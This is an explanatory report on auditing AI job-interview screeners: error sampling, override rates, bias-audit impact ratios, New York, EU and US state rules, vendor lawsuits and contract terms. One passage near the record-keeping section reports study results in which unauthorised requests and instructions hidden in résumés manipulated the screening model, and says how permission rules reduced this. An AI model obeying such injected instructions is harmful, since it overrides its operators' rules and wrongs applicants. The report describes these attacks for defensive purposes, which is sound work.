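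With only 40 people, the result is rough. Ten out of 40 is 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 41%. But the company can repeat this in each hiring round and pool the results. It can also hire those who do well and track their performance, which gives it data it would otherwise lack on people below the cutoff. Hoffman and colleagues could make such a comparison only because managers happened to hire some passed-over applicants later, whereas random admission creates it deliberately.

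An employer reluctant to interview people its screener rejected can add these interviews to its usual ones, so that no other applicant loses an interview. The company then risks only its interviewers' time, because it still hires only those who convince them.

### Close cases

Because scores vary between runs, the company could send everyone who scores within one standard deviation of the cutoff to a recruiter. In the earlier example, with a cutoff of 70 and a standard deviation of 4, the recruiter would review scores from 66 to 74, which might be 330 of the 2,200 applicants. Averaging four runs per applicant halves the standard deviation, so a band from 68 to 72 gives similar protection and might contain about 165 people. The extra runs usually cost much less than the recruiter's time.

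A person won't necessarily decide these cases better. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with an AI that was right 85% of the time introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Close to the cutoff, however, the screener's decision is partly luck, so a reviewer has fewer correct decisions to overturn.

This check doesn't catch large errors. If speech recognition garbles Rosa's best answer and she gets a 45, nobody will treat her as a close case, though the random sample might include her.

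### What an override rate can hide

The share of scores that recruiters overrule is easy to count and hard to interpret. It depends on three other rates:

override rate = (share of scores that are wrong × share of those the recruiter catches) + (share that are right × share of those the recruiter wrongly overrules)

An override rate near zero may mean that the screener is good or that the recruiter is inattentive. Suppose the recruiter never overrules a correct score. If 1% of scores are wrong and the recruiter catches them all, the override rate is 1%. It is also 1% if 10% of scores are wrong and the recruiter catches a tenth of them. A high rate is ambiguous too, since the recruiter could be carefully correcting a poor screener or stubbornly ignoring a good one.

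Planted test cases can help distinguish between these explanations. The company takes an answer that several recruiters have agreed is strong, attaches a low score of 2.1 and a plausible justification, and puts it in the recruiter's ordinary queue. It also plants weak answers with high scores, and some answers with correct scores to see whether the recruiter overrules those. Reviewers should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones they are. The software must keep these made-up applicants out of the real results.

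Suppose the recruiter corrects 4 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 20%, and never overrules a correct score. If the recruiter overrides 1% of scores for real applicants, then about 1% / 20% = 5% of those scores were wrong. But 4 out of 20 is compatible with a catch rate anywhere from 6% to 44%, so the share of wrong scores could be between about 2% and 17%. Planting more errors would narrow these ranges.

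The calculation also assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A nonsensical answer with a score of 4.8 tests only whether the recruiter is paying attention. The planted cases should include subtler mistakes, such as a good answer marked down for being hesitant.

The ICO's *Human review*, general guidance on AI decisions, suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, but doesn't report how well this works. Researchers already use a version of it in hiring experiments. Wilson and colleagues, for example, put an unqualified candidate in every list.

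### What to record

A record is useful if someone can reconstruct a decision from it months later. For Rosa, it should contain:

- the model and its version, and the version of the instructions it received;
- the rubric, weights and cutoff that applied that day;
- the transcript that the model scored, and the recording if there is one;
- every rating and total, including those from repeat runs;
- what the recruiter did, when, why, and whether they had already seen the score;
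- any exception, and who approved it.

The version numbers matter most when something goes wrong. If the vendor changes the model on 12 May and the company discovers in June that the new version penalises short answers, the company can use the version numbers to find everyone the new version rejected and rescore their answers. Without them, it would have to guess whom the change affected.

Exceptions need their own entry, separate from the rating. If a manager waives the calmness requirement for Tom and someone changes his rating to "met", anyone who later checks the ratings against his work will think the screener found him calm.

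The employer also has to decide who may make exceptions. Roy and colleagues tested what happens when an employee without permission asks the model to waive a requirement or change a decision. About 65% of these requests succeeded when the model had only the hiring rule to go on. Explicit permission rules, with users' requests clearly separated from the system's instructions, could cut this to about 1%. Similar protections reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in résumés from about 96% to less than 6%. It is safer still to prevent recruiters from changing ratings by talking to the model and have them enter overrides separately, under their own names.

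The ICO also says reviewers need the training to disagree with a tool and the authority to overturn its recommendation. But overturning a recommendation affects only one applicant. If the screener itself is faulty, someone must be able to stop its use, preferably someone whose targets don't depend on how fast the company fills jobs.

The person who decides whether to suspend the screener needs a limit set in advance. If the company had decided to tolerate wrong rejections of up to 1%, six wrong rejections in a sample of 150 would be enough to suspend it, because the 95% confidence interval, 1.5% to 8.5%, lies entirely above the limit. With a limit of 5%, the same result would be inconclusive and the company would have to read more transcripts. A sudden shift in the reference set's scores is another good reason to stop. The company should also decide beforehand who will read applications while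 the screener is off, or it will be hard to resist switching it back on.

### When an applicant asks for a person

Rejected applicants can also point out mistakes. They know what they said, so they can spot a garbled transcript faster than any reviewer. This matters especially for small groups. If 3% of the rejected applicants use a screen reader, a random sample of 150 will contain only about four or five of them. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), job seekers described rejections that left them unable to reach a person who might consider their application in context. These are their perceptions, and they couldn't see why an employer had turned them down, but a request for review would let someone find out.

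Applicants clearly want this option. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system they would rather face. The researchers varied six features at random, so they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people chose a system:

| Feature | Change in the chance of being chosen |
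|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +28.7 points |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 points |
| AI screens first, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +25.7 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +15.6 points |
| Option to ask for a human from the start | +12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 points |

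The value people placed on re-review hardly changed as the share of wrongly rejected applicants rose from 10% to 30%. If they valued it only for correcting mistakes, they should have valued it more in systems that made more of them. Wang and colleagues see this result as consistent with people valuing fair procedure partly for its own sake. But the descriptions didn't say how well the re-review worked, so people may have doubted that it would fix much.

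The small gap between the two kinds of human decision is surprising. When the AI "screens applicants first", the human decides only about those who pass, so Rosa still gets no human decision. The on-screen wording didn't make this explicit, so some participants may have assumed that a person would look at everyone.

An employer could please applicants with a review that corrects no errors. Zhou, Li and Cao (2026) study rejected applicants in *Rejected applicant reactions to artificial intelligence/human manager-based recruitment*. Zhao and Wei, discussing that study, caution that better reactions don't show that the decisions are more accurate.

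Requests for review don't measure the screener's error rate either. If 40 of the 2,000 rejected applicants ask for review and a recruiter reverses 10 decisions, the 25% reversal rate can't be applied to all 2,000, because the people who ask probably have better reasons than most to think the screener got them wrong. Whoever handles a request should rate the transcript before seeing the original score, as with the random sample.

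### What the checks cost

A 15-minute spoken interview produces roughly 2,000 words, which take about eight minutes to read. With time for the ratings, ten minutes per transcript is a reasonable assumption. For the parent company's 2,200 applicants, the checks would take:

| Check | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of rejections | 150 | 25 |
| Passed applicants mixed into the sample | 50 | 8 |
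| Close cases, after averaging four runs | 165 | 28 |
| Planted test cases | 20 | 3 |
| Reviews that applicants request | 40 | 7 |
| Half-hour interviews with randomly admitted applicants | 40 | 20 |
| Total | | 91 |

Whether 91 hours of checks is a lot depends on what the screener replaced. A 15-minute phone call with each of the 2,200 applicants would have taken recruiters 550 hours, and the checks use up about a sixth of that, but few employers would phone everyone. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) gives roughly one minute as the typical time to skim a résumé, so skimming them all would have taken about 37 hours. If the screener replaced skimming, the checks take more than twice the time it saves, and the company would have to justify it by better hiring instead of saved time.

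An employer that can't do every check should keep the random sample of rejections, since it takes the least work of any direct estimate of how many people the screener wrongly turned away. The work barely grows with the number of applicants. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Reading 10,000 transcripts would take nearly 1,700 hours, while reading a sample of 150 would still take 25. But even if the sample contained no mistakes, the upper limit of 2% would mean that up to about 200 people could have been wrongly rejected.

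## What do bias audits and oversight laws require, and what do they leave unseen?

A sample of 150 rejections can show an employer roughly how many good applicants its screener turns away, but it is too small to show whether most of those applicants belong to one group. To find that out, the employer has to compare the selection rates of different groups across all its applicants. The usual measure in the United States is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often.

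Suppose the parent company's screener passes 300 of 600 White applicants and 72 of 200 Black applicants:

300 / 600 = 50%, and 72 / 200 = 36%

impact ratio = 36% / 50% = 0.72

Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it. The company would have had to pass 80 of the 200 Black applicants, eight more than it did, to reach 0.8. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

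Chance can also produce a low ratio. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a gap as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant. They divide the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error:

z = (36% − 50%) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/600 + 1/200))

Here p is the selection rate of both groups together, 372 out of 800 or 46.5%. The result is about −3.4, well beyond the usual threshold of ±1.96. But if a smaller employer passed 30 of 60 White applicants and 7 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.70 and z only about −1.2. That employer would fail the four-fifths rule but couldn't tell from these numbers whether the gap was due to chance.

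The rule can also miss large gaps when a screener passes nearly everyone. If it passes 99% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.81, even though the screener rejects the second group 20 times as often.

### What an impact ratio can't explain

A ratio of 0.72 shows that the screener passed Black applicants less often, but not why. Speech recognition may have garbled more of their answers, the model may have rewarded a way of speaking that fewer of them use, or more of the White applicants may have had experience that the job really requires. Paired tests can help separate these explanations, but the ratio can't because it uses only the numbers of people who applied and passed.

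In December 2025, New York State added liability for discriminatory effects to its human rights law. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer whose AI has such an effect must show that its use is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. An employer can't show this with an impact ratio and needs evidence of validity, which few vendors publish.

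A good ratio doesn't show that a screener works, either. A screener that gave every applicant a random score would pass all groups at about the same rate but would be useless for hiring.

A hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule even when every stage passes it. If the résumé filter, the chatbot and the final interview each have an impact ratio of 0.9 for the same group, the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the 0.8 threshold. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment because testing one tool can't show the outcome of the whole process.

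### New York City's yearly audit

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed this phrase in its rules. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion.

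Two employers could therefore use the same chatbot and have different legal duties. If one rejects everyone who scores below 3.5, the law covers its screener. An employer that tells recruiters to give the score and the résumé equal weight can argue that the law doesn't apply, but most employers don't measure whether their recruiters do this.

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

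For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers use the median as their cutoff, and the ratio can change a lot with the cutoff. Suppose 600 applicants from one group average 70 points and 200 from another average 68, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The median is about 69.5:

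| Cutoff | First group above it | Second group above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.5 (the median) | 52% | 44% | 0.85 |
| 83 | 9.7% | 6.7% | 0.69 |

The ratio in the published audit would be 0.85 even if the employer interviewed only people who scored above 83. A recruiter can avoid this problem by calculating the ratio at the employer's own cutoff.

The law sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the results. They do have to tell applicants that they use such a tool and which qualifications it assesses. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) says employers need to offer another process only when some other law requires one, for example because of a disability, though DLA Piper describes the notice as informing people of a right to "opt out". Some vendors offer a choice anyway. HireVue lets candidates decline its AI interview,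 and Money Talks News reports that 4% did so at one company.

### What employers have published

To see how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Across all 391, they found 18 reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

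These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that seems to have no audit might not use AI, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or might have posted the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the missing audit was required. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

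Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. (The paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but nine out of 386 would make it about 98%.) Selective publication may partly explain why so few were low. A low ratio carries no penalty under Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

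Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more low ratios. They collected 116 audits published by early November 2024, contained in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any of them is low. All the low ratios concerned race or combinations of race and sex.

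The reports often lacked the information a recruiter would need to interpret a ratio. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job. In 83%, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group:

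lowest rate = selected / (applied + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

If another 100 of the parent company's applicants had not stated their race, and all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be between 24% (72 / 300) and 57% (172 / 300), depending on how many of them were selected. With the White rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.48 to 1.15. Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 by this calculation. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

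An employer's audit may also contain little or no data about its own applicants. The law lets auditors pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, even if the employers hire for different jobs and use different cutoffs. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably include results from the same analyses, according to Gerchick and colleagues. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit will tend to find similar rates for every group, however the tool scores real applicants.

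### Enforcement in New York

The city department mostly waits for complaints before it investigates. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing the two years to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

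The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set, including possible problems with the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and where employers had posted the results.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. But they also report the limits of the department's response. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, saying it lacked resources and had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, because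 the department is unlikely to find violations it rarely looks for.

Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a more aggressive department under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The alert is about the department's work in general, so it doesn't prove that hiring audits have become a priority. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

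The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. A discrimination lawsuit could cost a large employer far more than the fine, so it is tempting not to publish a bad result.

### What pooled results can hide

Bommasani and colleagues show what pooling can conceal. One of them, Kathleen Creel, doubts that recruiters read low-scoring applications. They studied pymetrics, a vendor whose applicants play online games instead of answering questions. They did not test HireVue, though Money Talks News might suggest they did by mentioning the study right after giving HireVue's market share.

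The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The data agreement gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research. The games measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current workers from people chosen at random from its database. The model then recommended or rejected each applicant.

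When the researchers pooled all the applications, every group passed the four-fifths rule. When they examined each position separately, many positions did not:

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

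The last column includes only positions with enough applicants who had stated their race, and it corrects for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions. Without that correction, the share for Black applicants would be 17.6%. The affected positions were popular, and about 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed.

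Pooling results from different jobs can hide gaps between groups, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a screener passes 60% of men and 40% of women for warehouse jobs, but 40% of men and 60% of women for customer service. If all four groups have the same number of applicants, the ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is 0.67 for each job but 1.0 when the jobs are pooled. US guidelines call for analysis by job, but New York City's worked example for Local Law 144 appears to merge data from different jobs and employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report every position separately.

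The study also weakens vendors' common reassurance that they withhold identifying details from their models. Amazon's Connect Talent, for example, gives its models no names or zip codes, according to its product lead. But the pymetrics games didn't openly reveal anyone's race either, and the company tried to remove bias from every model it built. An interview contains many more clues about a person's background than a game does.

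The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say whether the rejected people would have done the jobs well or whether any employer broke the law. The models are also older than today's chatbots and worked differently. The results are good evidence that pooled ratios can hide gaps, but Rosa's employer can't use them to work out how large the gaps in its own screener are.

Some people apply to several employers that use the same vendor. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. The difference may be partly because the vendor, pymetrics, reused a person's game results for up to 330 days. An employer could not tell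 from its own impact ratios that an applicant was rejected everywhere, because it sees only its own decisions.

### Oversight and explanations in Europe

European law focuses more on the people who supervise a screener and on what applicants can find out. The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Bommasani and colleagues say the duties for these systems begin in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027.

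Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness may not be enough, since an AI's advice can sway even people who have a low opinion of it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An employer could train its recruiters and give them an override button, and they could still miss most wrong scores.

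Article 26 requires the employer to follow the vendor's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If the employer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. Six months may be too short to compare scores with job performance, so an employer that wants to check validity should keep what it lawfully can for longer.

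Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Rosa could learn that a low rating for calmness put her score below the cutoff. But if the employer passes on only the model's written justification, she may get a plausible reason that had no effect on the rating.

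Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment, so it already affects interviews. It probably covers a screener that judges Rosa's calmness from her voice, but not one that scores what her transcript says about an angry customer.

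Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, currently restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If an employer is allowed to make such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented, the employer must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding. The case concerned a loan and the German credit agency SCHUFA, but the reasoning could easily apply to a chatbot whose low scores nearly always lead to rejection, even if the vendor argues that it only supplies a score and the employer decides.

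In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in an intelligible form, which of her data were used in the check and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, the kind of information a paired test produces. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

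The UK relaxed its version of these rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows automated decisions in more circumstances but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Employers must still tell applicants about a significant automated decision and let them obtain human intervention and contest it. These requirements apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, and a manager who only glances at red scores before rejecting everyone may not meet that standard.

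The ICO has also audited companies that sell AI recruitment tools. In November 2024, it reported making almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part. Some tools had let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and others had guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. Outside researchers rarely obtain such findings from inside real companies. But Zhao and Wei note that regulators who run such audits may leave out the vendors' names and details of the models. A recruiter therefore can't always tell whether the ICO audited the tool they use.

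### American laws beyond New York City

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about discriminatory effects, and the EEOC removed its guidance on AI the same year. The underlying discrimination laws still apply, and Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that they protect applicants whom an automated tool rejects before any human review. The main federal law on race and sex discrimination covers only employers with at least 15 workers. If Rosa's shop were a separate business, that law might not cover it, but state law might.

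California's employment regulations have applied explicitly to automated decision systems since October 2025. They don't require a bias audit, but a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. From January 2027, the state's separate privacy rules add duties for larger businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about hiring, including giving notice before using the system and explaining its logic on request. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes employers' obligations as increasingly complex.

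An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The law also requires notice, but the detailed notice rules were still a draft in June, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The draft explicitly includes résumé screening and interview analytics.

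An older Illinois law specifically covers recorded video interviews. Before using AI to analyse them, employers must explain how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates, and get the applicant's consent. If they rely only on the AI to choose people for in-person interviews, they must also report the race and ethnicity of those who advance and those who don't. From an explanation of general characteristics, Rosa would learn that the system scores "communication", but not that it takes off points for "I think".

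Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that would have required employers to assess the effects of high-risk systems and let people appeal decisions. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) lists Colorado among the states with further legislative changes this year, so descriptions of the original text may be out of date. Connecticut has also passed a law that regulates automated employment tools.

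Federal legislation could override some state rules. The White House proposed a single national standard in March, but the proposal isn't binding. A draft bill from June would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Sheppard considers this narrower than earlier proposals. State laws on how employers use screeners might still apply, since they don't regulate model development.

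### Claims against vendors

Lawsuits could reveal more about screeners than most of these laws do, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. In the best-known case, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday and never got one.

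In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of those employers. In May 2025, she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, who could choose to join. Workday denies the allegations, and neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

Even without a verdict, the agency ruling gives vendors a stronger reason to test their products and keep the results, because they could be liable for screening decisions. In July 2025, the judge also ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a company it had bought. But courts often keep technical evidence confidential, so employers may never see what the plaintiffs learn.

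The case against Eightfold, another vendor, is more directly about disclosure. In January 2026, two job seekers sued it in California, alleging that it collects information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5 without the safeguards required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The act covers reports that outside companies compile about people for decisions on credit or employment. Eightfold disputes the claims and says it uses information that applicants share or its customers provide.

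If the courts accept the plaintiffs' theory, an employer would need an applicant's authorisation to obtain such a report, and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also dispute errors, such as a garbled transcript. They might not learn how the score works, because the Act's general right to see one's file excludes "risk scores or predictors", and a vendor would probably argue that a hiring score is one.

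The complaint over HireVue is about one person's access to an interview. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. Those agencies investigate such complaints, so this is not a lawsuit, although Money Talks News calls it one. The groups allege that Intuit refused the woman's request for human captioning and that HireVue's automated interview disadvantaged her. Both companies reject the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit did not use an AI assessment for the interview.

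As that last dispute shows, an applicant who has just finished a video interview can't tell whether software scored it, a person watched it, or both. An investigator could find out from the system's records without first deciding whether anyone discriminated.

### What an employer can demand by contract

An employer doesn't have to wait for a court. Wright and colleagues observe that employers and the auditors they hire typically lack direct access to the vendor's system and training data. The best time to ask for access is before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale. These terms would let a recruiter run the checks that the laws don't require:

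| Contract term | What the employer could do with it |
|---|---|
| A test environment identical to the live system, and permission to test it | Find out which signals change the score |
| The complete scoring formula, including minimum ratings and automatic rejections | Check how the ratings lead to a decision |
| Notice before any change to the model, instructions or cutoff | Rerun the reference set before real applicants are affected |
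| Export of transcripts, ratings, totals and version numbers | Reconstruct a decision and compare scores with job performance |
| Results by job and at the employer's own cutoff | Calculate impact ratios that describe its own hiring |
| The full bias audit, with the sources of its data and the number of people missing | Judge whether the audit says anything about its applicants |
| The validation study and the model version it tested | Check whether a claim of validity applies to this product |
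| The right to suspend scoring without paying a penalty | Stop a faulty screener while continuing to collect answers |

The employer's contract with the vendor should explicitly permit testing. Software contracts sometimes forbid customers to probe a product or publish the results, and a vendor could object that submitting several hundred invented applicants violates its terms. The contract should also let the employer share test results with regulators, courts and affected applicants.

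Vendors have legitimate reasons to refuse some requests. If a vendor published its full instructions to the model, competitors could copy the instructions and applicants could write answers to suit them. A confidentiality agreement would reduce much of this risk. Gerchick and colleagues suggest another option, which is to give auditors a connection that lets them run any test on the system without seeing its internal parameters. An employer could ask for the same access for an auditor it chooses.

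An indemnity, the vendor's promise to pay for the employer's losses, may cover the cost of a lawsuit if the vendor caused the problem and has enough money. It doesn't stop Rosa from suing the employer, and it won't help if the contract excludes discrimination claims or makes the employer responsible for every decision. A sentence such as "the customer makes all final hiring decisions" may make the employer responsible for every decision, even when the vendor's software hides low scorers by default. Creel told USA TODAY that having a human in the process is partly how companies "sort of legally defend themselves".

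The appliance shop has much less bargaining power than its parent company, and a large vendor is unlikely to rewrite a standard contract for six hires a year. But the shop can ask for a free trial, use it to score 20 pairs of test answers, and choose another product if the vendor forbids the test. It could also use the chatbot only to collect answers and have a person read them all. For a few dozen applicants, that would take less time than negotiating the contract.
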